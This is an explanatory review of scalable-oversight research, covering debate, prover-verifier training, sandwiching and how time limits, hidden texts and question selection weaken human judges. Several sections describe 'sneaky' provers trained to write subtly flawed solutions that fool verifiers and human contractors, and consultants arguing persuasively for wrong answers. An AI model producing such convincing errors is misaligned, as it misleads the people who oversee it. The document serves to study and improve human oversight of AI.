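# Time-limited human judges as the test of debate and of training AI for checkable answers

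## What the human judge measures and what counts as ground truth

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. Debate and prover–verifier training are two proposed methods. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In prover–verifier training, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Both methods are meant for systems whose work no available expert can check, so nobody could score a test of the methods on that work. Researchers therefore recruit people with little time, information or expertise, give them answers to judge, and count how often the judges are right.

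*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system copies the demonstration. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too hard for a person to demonstrate, but the person can recognise a good result, and that is enough to train on. Harder tasks produce answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to find. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, rewards the answers that people rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are.

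In debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, two agents each state an answer to the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, only to follow the point once an agent makes it. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can solve the problems in the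 class NP by checking a single submitted answer. The same judge, watching a debate between perfect players, can solve every problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and, most theorists believe, much more. People are not polynomial-time algorithms, and Irving and colleagues leave the question of whether debate works with human judges to experiment.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses one persuader instead of two. A powerful but untrusted prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and a weaker, trusted verifier gives the answer. The verifier is rewarded for being right and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not it is true, so the two cooperate when "yes" is correct and compete when it is not. The verifier should be complete, meaning that some prover can always bring it to "yes" when that is the right answer, and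 sound, meaning that no prover can do so when it is the wrong one. Having the verifier commit to its strategy first gives the prover a reason to send real proofs, whereas a prover that commits first does best by sending messages that carry no information. The experiments used small neural networks and no people. In one, the verifier could inspect only part of an image and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages against it. The verifier still scored 0.99 on resisting false claims, compared with zero for one trained beside a purely cooperative prover.

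Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained one model to play both a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. Checkability is how well the verifier can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from the sneaky prover. Legibility is how well people can do the same by reading, which the researchers measured by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution.

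### Sandwiching

To score a judge, an experimenter has to know the answer while the judge does not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, where nobody can tell whether debate gave the right answer. The paper proposes starting with simple domains in which the experimenter knows the answer and keeps it from the judge.

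Sandwiching is a standard way to test whether non-experts can supervise a model that is more capable than they are at some task but less capable than experts. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the method from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The non-experts must get reliable answers out of the model. They may use any technique except getting help from the experts, which includes consulting anything the experts have already written. The experts mark the work at the end. The researchers expect future supervisors to be in the same position as the non-experts, with a capable but untrustworthy system and no straightforward way to be certain of any decision, but in the experiment the experts can catch mistakes.

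Their own trial was a reduced version that replaced the experts with the recorded answers of two multiple-choice datasets. MMLU contains exam questions in many specialist subjects, and QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had to answer within five minutes. Unaided participants averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. The model alone scored 66% and 67% at best, and people who could chat with the model reached 75% and 77%. Published estimates are 90% for experts on MMLU and 93.5% for unhurried readers on QuALITY.

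Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task from their results because those two outperformed the model without its help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), and the study needed supervisors less capable than the model. They acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to detect cases where the model's help is useless. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which is impossible when the answer is unknown.

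### Three meanings of ground truth

The phrase "ground truth" can refer to three parts of such an experiment, and arguments about the results go wrong when the meaning shifts from one to another.

In the plainest sense, ground truth is the reference label, the answer recorded as correct in the dataset. For Kirchner and colleagues it is a known numerical answer, which a program compares with the last line of each solution. For Michael and colleagues, whose judges followed debates about science-fiction stories they had not read, it is the option that the question's writer marked as correct. The judge does not supply the label and cannot change it, but the people who write answer keys make mistakes. The debaters in the science-fiction study, who had read the stories, rated some of the marked answers as arguable or plainly wrong, and the researchers estimated from these ratings that accuracy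 was unlikely to rise much above 92.5%. The label may also be based on something slightly different from what the judge is asked to assess. In the mathematics study, the program checks only the final answer, but the contractors who acted as judges were told to judge the solution. A contractor who rejected bad reasoning that happened to end in the right number would therefore be scored as wrong.

Judge accuracy is the share of judgements that agree with the reference label. Researchers use it to evaluate the method, inferring that debate helped if people judge more accurately with it than without it. This inference can be wrong even when every label is right. Anil and colleagues chose not to evaluate their method by the verifier's accuracy during training, because the verifier might have picked up a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the right answer.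 They also wanted a verifier that would be robust to provers stronger than the one it had trained with.

Human judges can also find tells that give away the dishonest debater. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can ruin the game by asking each player to spend fifteen seconds naming details, which is easy for the honest player and hard for a human liar. An AI debater might be able to lie that quickly, so a judge's success with this tactic would show little about debate between AI systems. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they released each pair of speeches only once both were in.

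A judge can also learn the correct answers from the labels. Irving and colleagues ran a small trial in which a neural network judged debates about handwritten digits from six visible pixels. They trained this judge beforehand and then froze it. If it had kept learning from the correct answers alongside the debaters, it would have used knowledge that debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The frozen judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on pixels that the debaters chose.

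The third meaning concerns the present-day judge as a stand-in for a future supervisor who faces a stronger system. Irving and colleagues acknowledged the substitution. Existing systems were mostly weaker than people, so they suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, which let the debaters know more than the judge without having to reason better. An experiment can have sound labels, no tells and high accuracy, and still model the future badly. A debater can use a short quotation to fill a gap for a judge who has not seen a story, but no quotation may be enough for a judge who cannot follow the reasoning. What makes a label correct also differs. Michael and colleagues note that their judges were in effect working out what a question writer had in mind. When a person puts a real question to a deployed system, there is no separate question writer, and any ambiguity has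 to be settled by that person's own situation and purposes.

Supporters and critics of the two methods can easily agree on an answer key, but they disagree about what a rise in judge accuracy proves and how closely a hurried or uninformed judge resembles that future supervisor.

### Two ways of being wrong

A judge who rules on a single answer can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Suppose two judges each rule on the same 100 answers, 50 of which are correct.

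| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 48 | 32 |
| Correct answers rejected (false rejections) | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 32 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 18 | 2 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The two judges would supervise a model very differently. The lenient judge accepts 66 answers, more than a quarter of them wrong. The strict judge accepts 34 answers, only two of them wrong, but rejects over a third of the correct ones. If a model were trained on their verdicts, the lenient judge would reward it for many convincing errors.

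Accuracy depends on the mix of answers too. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *r* the false rejection rate (the share of correct answers that the judge rejects) and *a* the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts). Then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

If nine in ten answers were correct and neither judge changed habits, the lenient judge would score 92.8% and the strict one 67.2%. Kirchner et al. and Michael et al. both kept the mix of correct and incorrect answers close to half and half, so blind guessing would score 50%.

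A complete verifier never falsely rejects the helpful prover's correct solutions, and a sound verifier never falsely accepts a solution, even one that an adversary wrote to deceive it. Testing a verifier on a model's ordinary mistakes reveals little about its soundness, because nobody chose those mistakes for being convincing.

Consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, shows both errors in real judges. In this setup, which Michael and colleagues introduced as their baseline, the judge sees two possible answers but hears from only one adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the limit on argument per round is the same. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the system may be arguing skilfully for a falsehood. Judges scored 74% with human consultants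 and 80% with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in the same role, but the mistakes ran in opposite directions. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4, judges rejected the wrong answer in 87% of cases but accepted the right one in only 74%, so false rejections were more common. In debate the two errors cannot be separated, because a judge who picks the wrong one of two answers has also rejected the right one.

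### Why use people at all

Model judges are cheaper than human ones, and both lines of work rely on them. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive for every debate and suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of them. Kirchner and colleagues did all the training in their mathematics study against small verifier models. In each case the model stands in for a person, so someone has to check it against human judges. Kirchner and colleagues did so because they "eventually care about" legibility to humans, and they were surprised that legibility to small models seemed to carry over.

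Irving and Askell made the fuller case for human experiments. They argued that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. Judges who can follow an argument and will drop a bias once someone exposes it may reach answers far beyond their unaided ability. But if judges welcome anything that confirms their biases, debaters trained to please them will learn to exploit this, and the judges will end up further from the truth. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, though they called this only an intuition. Nobody knew whether people were above that threshold, and experiments with a model as the judge could not settle the question.

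One of their informal trials shows the kind of failure they had in mind. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert did not know about the misunderstanding and never corrected it. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt to ask questions, and everyone who judged the transcript identified the honest side.

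In 2019, programs could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell wanted people to play the debaters as well as the judge. Language models can now do the debating, but the case for human judges does not depend on that earlier limitation. What researchers learn about how people weigh arguments should keep some of its value when the training method changes because, as Irving and Askell put it, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They worried most that an experiment would make a method seem to work when it does not, for instance because the human debaters were poor liars.

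Another advantage of human judges is that researchers can check that they don't already know the answer. The stories in the study by Michael and colleagues are in the public domain and were probably in GPT-4's training data, so a model judge might have remembered the plot. The human judges, by contrast, began within five points of even odds in 91% of debates. The drawback is that human judging is hard to scale. Irving and Askell could not rule out that real training would need thousands or tens of thousands of people, whereas Bowman and colleagues had ten participants, Michael and colleagues had nineteen, who debated as well as judged, and Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors in their main test.

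## How experiments make the judge weaker than the system being judged

Most human judges are capable adults, and many could find the answers unaided with the right materials and enough time. Experimenters therefore put them at a disadvantage by limiting their time, hiding the text that contains the answer, or asking about a subject they have never studied.

### A clock, a hidden text or an unfamiliar subject

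The simplest way to weaken the judge is to limit their time. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds per mathematics solution. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a long story and two opposing arguments about it. The time limit represents a future in which AI systems produce far more work than people have time to check.

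Parrish and colleagues describe two situations in which people cannot readily check an answer. A dense technical text requires expert knowledge, while a long text may contain an answer that anyone could find given a lot of time. They studied long texts, and a time limit suits that case because it limits effort but not understanding. A contractor who misses a faulty step of algebra in 45 seconds may know the algebra well enough to catch the mistake in another few minutes, but extra time would not help a supervisor who doesn't know the algebra.

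In the hidden-text design, the debaters can read the source and the judge cannot. This represents a system that has read more than its supervisor ever could. Michael and colleagues used this design, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge still sees some of the text, because the debaters quote from it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two debaters could together reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round, so a long enough debate would have removed the judge's disadvantage. The researchers therefore deducted 0.05 points for each extra round. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability of *p*, after choosing to continue *t* times, scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. For a judge at even odds whose confidence matches their accuracy, another round improves the expected score only if the judge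 expects it to raise their confidence above about 63%.

Hiding the story from the judge limits the judge's information but not their reasoning, since they can follow any passage a debater quotes. Michael and colleagues call this a "limited notion of expertise gap", and Khan and colleagues note that future models may surpass their supervisors in reasoning or some other skill. The design also depends on debaters having evidence to show the judge, here quotations that software checks against the story. A model may know something from its training but have no passage to cite for it.

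Questions beyond the judge's expertise come closest to the future that worries researchers, since the judge lacks both the facts and the ability to work with them. But experimenters can't easily measure how much a judge lacks. When the judge's disadvantage is a hidden text, they can ask people the question without the text. In Khan and colleagues' test, people choosing between two answers this way were right 60% of the time, whereas the researchers expected at least 89% from people who could read the text. Experimenters can't remove and restore a person's knowledge of chemistry in the same way. People half-remember school courses, and they learn from the arguments as they read. Some supposed non-experts turn out to have expertise, like the two whom Bowman and colleagues excluded. Experimenters also can't tell from a wrong verdict whether the judge was missing a fact, which a debater could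 have supplied, or couldn't follow the argument.

Khan and colleagues tried a version of this with GPT-4 as the debaters and a weaker model, Claude 2, as the judge of exam questions. The judge did no better with the debates than without them, and the researchers suspected that it was too weak to weigh the arguments. They also found that a debater with the wrong answer often conceded on such questions, whereas debaters can find quotations for either side in a long story. They recommended hidden-text experiments partly for these practical reasons, which have more to do with the models of the time than with the supervision problem.

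### The speed–accuracy curve

Psychologists have studied how time pressure affects judgement for over a century. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with how long they took. The leading explanation is that people collect evidence until they have enough to answer, and that under time pressure they settle for less, so chance fluctuations in the early evidence cause more errors. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was mostly moving. They were right 86.8% of the time when they could take as long as they liked, and 77.8% when they faced a heavy penalty for taking more than 1.4 seconds.

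A plot of accuracy against time usually starts near chance, rises, and levels off. For a choice between two answers, Baek and Park (2021), in *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem*, write the curve as

accuracy = 0.5 + λ(1 − e^(−γ(*T* − δ))), for *T* greater than δ.

Here *T* is the time taken, and δ is the time a person needs before doing better than guessing. The rate γ sets how fast accuracy rises, and λ sets how far above 50% it levels off.

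Two groups can differ on one of these quantities and match on the others. Heitz and Engle asked people to identify the middle letter in a row of distracting letters, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working-memory capacity both started near chance and reached about the same final accuracy, but the high-capacity group got there faster. Heitz calls a result from a single deadline "only a snapshot of performance". Here, a test with one deadline would have shown a difference between the groups if the deadline was in the middle of the range, but none if it was generous.

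The same problem arises when people judge two styles of solution. Suppose after 45 seconds they correctly judge 75% of plainly written solutions and 60% of densely written ones. The invented figures below follow the formula, with δ at five seconds, and give three possible outcomes for the dense style.

| Style of solution | 45 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 80% | 80% |
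| Dense, with the same content as the plain style | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Dense, with steps missing | 60% | 64% | 65% |
| Dense, with more detail than the plain style | 60% | 73% | 89% |

If the dense solutions have the same content and only take longer to read, the plain style's advantage vanishes by ten minutes. If they leave out steps that readers cannot reconstruct, the advantage persists. If they spell out details that the plain style skips, patient readers can find errors that they would miss in the plain version, and the advantage reverses. An experiment at 45 seconds would give the same result in all three cases. The formula comes from tasks that last about a second, and it may not fit someone checking a page of algebra. However, the example only needs accuracy to rise at different speeds towards different ceilings.

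The curve also helps distinguish the handicaps. A time limit stops judges while their accuracy could still improve. Hiding the text or choosing an unfamiliar subject lowers the highest accuracy they can reach, and extra time with the same arguments may do little to raise it.

Experimenters need several time limits to trace the curve. Heitz puts the minimum at three and says that five to eight are common. Baek and Park estimate that an experiment that needs 100 responses without time limits may need 800 to 1,000 with them. Judging studies have a further problem, because a person who has already judged a solution cannot judge it afresh under a different limit. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in pilot trials and found virtually no difference, but those trials don't show what effect an hour with the story would have had.

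### Altered images and hurried viewers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, such as a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images can fool people too. They altered photographs so that ten image-recognition networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, and the reverse. Then they showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between the two labels.

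The experiment used a short exposure to make small effects visible. People label ordinary photographs almost perfectly when they can look for a long time, so a slight disturbance is unlikely to show in their accuracy. A brief look also leaves the brain less time for the feedback processing that these networks lack.

People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes on them than on control images, to which the researchers had added the same alteration upside down, so the alterations did more than degrade the picture. In another condition, neither label was right. For example, a person sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". People chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than chance.

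Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the images fool people in a hurry but not people with unlimited time. They had much less evidence for the claim about unlimited time. They ran no controlled condition with long viewing. Instead, they inspected the images themselves, invited readers to do the same, and surveyed 13 people by email about one picture of a spider. They also took the correct label for each image to be whatever unhurried people had called the original photograph. They acknowledged that fooling viewers with no time limit would require a better source of ground truth than human labels.

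Five years later, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested people without a time limit. Those sorting cats from dogs got 13.5% of the altered images wrong, against 8.9% of the control images. Because the alterations were strong enough that they might have covered useful parts of the picture, the researchers ran further experiments, some with much fainter alterations. People compared two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices still leaned slightly towards the version that the networks scored higher for that label. Longer viewing therefore protects people less than the 2018 paper suggested.

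### How hurried readers helped choose the questions

People working under a time limit also influence debate experiments that do not limit the judge's time, because they helped select the questions. Most debate studies with human judges draw on *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test how well models understand long texts. They hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions about it, with four possible answers per question.

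Five annotators then answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and the options, pressed a button to reveal the text, and had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to answer. Each question also got three or five annotations from people who read the whole text with no time limit and said whether the question was clear. The researchers took the majority answer as the reference label, which differed from the writer's answer for about 4% of questions. They dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most of the untimed readers found unclear, and kept 6,737 of 7,620.

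The hard subset contains the 3,360 questions, almost exactly half, that most of the timed annotators got wrong. The writers received bonuses for producing such questions and feedback on which ones had worked, so the timed annotators affected how the questions were written as well as how the researchers sorted them.

Debate researchers have narrowed the selection further. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used only hard questions that every unhurried annotator had answered correctly. They also cut the four options to two, keeping the correct answer and the wrong one that unhurried readers had rated most tempting. Parrish et al. chose some of their wrong options because at least three of five timed annotators had picked them. A judge who answers such a question quickly may do worse than chance.

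Selecting questions this way ensures that the original hurried readers score low, partly by chance. Suppose that 60% of all hurried readers would get a certain question right. Most of a random group of five will still get it wrong about 32% of the time, and the question will then count as hard. The next group of hurried readers will do better on it without any help from a debate. An experiment therefore needs its own comparison group answering the same questions to show that debate improved scores, and cannot rely on the original annotators' scores.

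The selection also picks up flawed questions, because hurried readers get badly worded questions wrong as well as difficult ones. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the texts to new readers with no time limit, the majority answer matched the reference label on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. Requiring every unhurried annotator to agree removes many of the flawed questions, but it also removes questions on which careful readers disagree, and a supervisor might most want help with those.

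The questions that remain are hard mainly for people who haven't read the story. They require only slightly more reading than the easy ones. Unhurried annotators said that a question needed at least a third of the text in 26.1% of their ratings of hard questions, against 21.7% for easy ones. These annotators, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, needed 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer all twenty questions about it. Success on the hard questions is evidence that a method can make up for a lack of time or of access to the text, but they are a weak test of whether it can make up for a lack of ability.

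## The 45-second test of prover–verifier training

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published the main human test of prover–verifier training in July 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family that are now several generations old. They chose mathematics partly to avoid hidden texts, because they wanted the prover to be more capable than the verifier and not merely better informed. This was true of the two models, since the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It was not true of the human judges, because the problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic and that most adults can solve. A time limit, along with a ban on scratch paper and calculators, held the judges back.

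### The training loop

The researchers split the training problems in half, one half for the prover and one for the verifier. Training ran in rounds, each starting with the verifier, which learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against that verifier by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigned it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. In the sneaky role, it was told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out.

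The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem. Let *V* be the verifier's score for one solution and *V̄* the average score in the batch. Let *s* be +1 if the final answer suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −1 if it does not. Then

reward = *s*(*V* − *V̄*) if *V* is above *V̄*, and −1 otherwise.

In either role, the prover therefore received the highest reward when its answer suited that role and its solution convinced the verifier more than the others in the batch did. A solution with a below-average score received a reward of −1, whatever its answer.

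A round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Those wrong solutions then went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so tricks that had worked tended to stop working. Both models started every round from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changed.

The verifier could have learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes. To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained another very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. By the end of the first round it guessed almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. The two styles stayed easy to tell apart under a different reward, which gave a fixed penalty to any answer that did not suit the role, but the researchers did not try that version on people. Training led to solutions that were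 hard to follow when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and also when it was as large as the prover.

### What the contractors judged

For comparison, the researchers trained a correctness-only model from the same starting point, rewarding it only when a program found its final answer correct. Its solutions grew longer because it worked each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

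The human judges were 75 paid contractors. They saw solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each model and test problem, the researchers took at most one correct and one incorrect solution. They assigned these at random, gave each person a balanced mix, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four contractors whose results looked like guessing. Nobody worked for more than four hours in total, which limited practice and fatigue. The contractors' pay did not depend on accuracy, and they received no feedback on their judgements.

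After pressing a button, a contractor saw the problem and one proposed solution, and had 45 seconds to mark the solution true or false. Contractors saw no opposing solution or argument. The researchers asked them to judge whether the whole solution was valid and to forgive awkward language. They also warned that there might not be time to read everything, saying "this is by design", and told contractors to make a best guess if they were about to run out of time.

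Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were less accurate on the correctness-only model's solutions and took longer to reach correct verdicts. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions. A doubling of errors could mean a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% or from 80% to 60%, so we can't work out the contractors' accuracy from the ratio alone.

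Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round, and they reached correct verdicts faster. By the last round, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, so the solutions from earlier rounds must have been harder to judge than the starting model's. The helpful prover became better at mathematics without ending up harder to check, but the test does not show that prover–verifier training made solutions easier to check than they were at the start.

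### The legibility tax

According to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much as the correctness-only model's. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, the accuracy a model gives up so that others can check its work. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. Together these figures would put the starting model at about 40%.

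The comparison may overstate the legibility tax. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write plainly also restricted how it worked the problem out. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and a second write the explanation. They also noted that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. Using a single model with two prompts as both the helpful and sneaky provers may also have inflated the tax. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, perhaps because the same weights were learning to produce wrong answers, and the contractors judged solutions from that stage.

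Kim and Lee tried the two-model arrangement. They first trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, solely to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a smaller verifier could check it. Training penalized the translator for changing the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which received the correct answer, learned to write convincing solutions that ended in a wrong one. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translator 56.9%, and a model with ordinary prover–verifier training 22.3%.

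That last figure is a weak point of comparison. The untrained base model scored 9.6%, so Kim and Lee's version of ordinary prover–verifier training kept only about a quarter of the gain from correctness-only training, compared with half at OpenAI. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

Only models checked the translations. As evidence that people would find them legible, Kim and Lee offer sample outputs, which they describe as generally shorter and more structured in later rounds. A human test would be especially useful because the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of the test problems. When the answer was wrong, training penalized the translator for an above-average verifier score. Nobody has measured whether this makes the mistakes easier for a person to notice.

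Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off among 12 openly available models, again with models as the only readers. They gave a small model progressively longer openings of a larger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small model then reached the right answer. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked eleventh in how much its reasoning helped, whereas Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The study used only reasoning that had reached the right answer, so it tested how well a reader can follow good work but not how well it can catch bad work.

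Few studies in this literature use human readers. Roytburg and colleagues note that two 2025 studies of the legibility of reasoning, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Jose, also used AI judges, while Bhambri and colleagues asked people.

### Solutions written to mislead

The incorrect solutions in the main test were ordinary mistakes by models trying to get the answer right, and none came from the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility to people as requiring that people accept correct outputs and are not fooled by incorrect ones that look similar. The main test provides little evidence about whether people would be fooled.

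The paper's abstract reports that human accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as training went on. The evidence for this comes from an earlier pilot, which the researchers call potentially flawed.

| | Main test | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75 | 10 |
| Time per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Source of solutions | Starting model, correctness-only model, helpful prover | Sneaky prover, and a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier |
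| How contractors received them | Random assignment | Earliest round first, over about a month |

Contractors in the pilot judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell in later rounds. Because they worked through the rounds in order, boredom or tiredness could have caused this decline even if the solutions had not changed. Practice would instead have improved their accuracy, in which case the true decline was steeper than measured. The researchers suspected that either effect might have distorted the data, and the pilot cannot separate them.

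There is some independent evidence that the sneaky solutions became subtler. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of short portions of each solution. The worst portion still scored very low, but the average rose, which suggests the flaws were confined to a smaller part of the text.

If the decline is real, it is bad news for human legibility as the paper defines it. The small verifiers did become harder to fool. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, the attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for as long as the researchers continued it. But a verifier was trained on thousands of the sneaky prover's earlier tricks, with the correct labels attached. The contractors had no such training or feedback, so they had to judge increasingly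 polished deceptions with only the skill they started with.

Changing how solutions are presented can unintentionally make wrong answers more persuasive. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted models to highlight the key facts in a question and the places where the solution used them. People checked the solutions under a time limit. Highlighting cut their average time from 62 seconds to 47 and helped them recognise correct answers, but it also led them to accept more wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, which can hide an increase in wrong answers accepted.

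### Length, labels and the choice of problems

The correctness-only model's solutions kept getting longer. At about 8,000 steps they hit the maximum length, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply. Contractors judged two versions of the model, the later one from 7,000 steps. They may have done badly on that version simply because they could not finish reading the solutions.

The 45-second limit was tight. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or roughly 180 words in 45 seconds. The rate of 252 words a minute in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* would allow 189. Both rates are for plain reading, and checking sums in one's head is slower.

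The sample task that Kirchner and colleagues print is to find the total weight of five animals and their container. The question has 57 words and the solution about 180, leaving out the calculations. An average reader would need a minute to read both, and in 45 seconds could read the question and about two-thirds of the solution.

People also take longer than 45 seconds when nobody hurries them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked solutions to GSM8K problems with no time limit. Those who read plain text took 65 seconds per solution on average and judged 73.5% of them correctly. Nine in ten of the solutions contained a deliberate error, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, and the plain-text readers must have accepted between 18% and 29% of the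 wrong solutions. Other students saw the same reasoning as colour-coded steps, pseudo-code or a diagram and scored between 81% and 86% without taking longer, so layout alone can change judge accuracy by up to 12 points.

To see what length can do by itself, suppose that each wrong solution has one faulty step, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. A judge accepts any solution in which they have found no fault. If they read a share *c* of each solution, they accept all the correct ones and catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of each,

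judge accuracy = 0.5 + *c*/2.

A judge who has time to read only 120 words would score 100% on solutions of that length, 75% on solutions twice as long and 67% on solutions three times as long, even if all the solutions were equally clear.

Longer solutions can also lead to errors when the judge has no time limit. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who checks a model's claim piece by piece and sometimes makes mistakes. Each extra check helps to expose a false claim, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true one. Someone who wrongly faults one sound step in twenty, and rejects the solution whenever that happens, would accept 74% of correct six-step solutions but only 54% of correct twelve-step ones. The paper's trials used one model to question another, with no human participants, so they don't show how often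 people make such mistakes.

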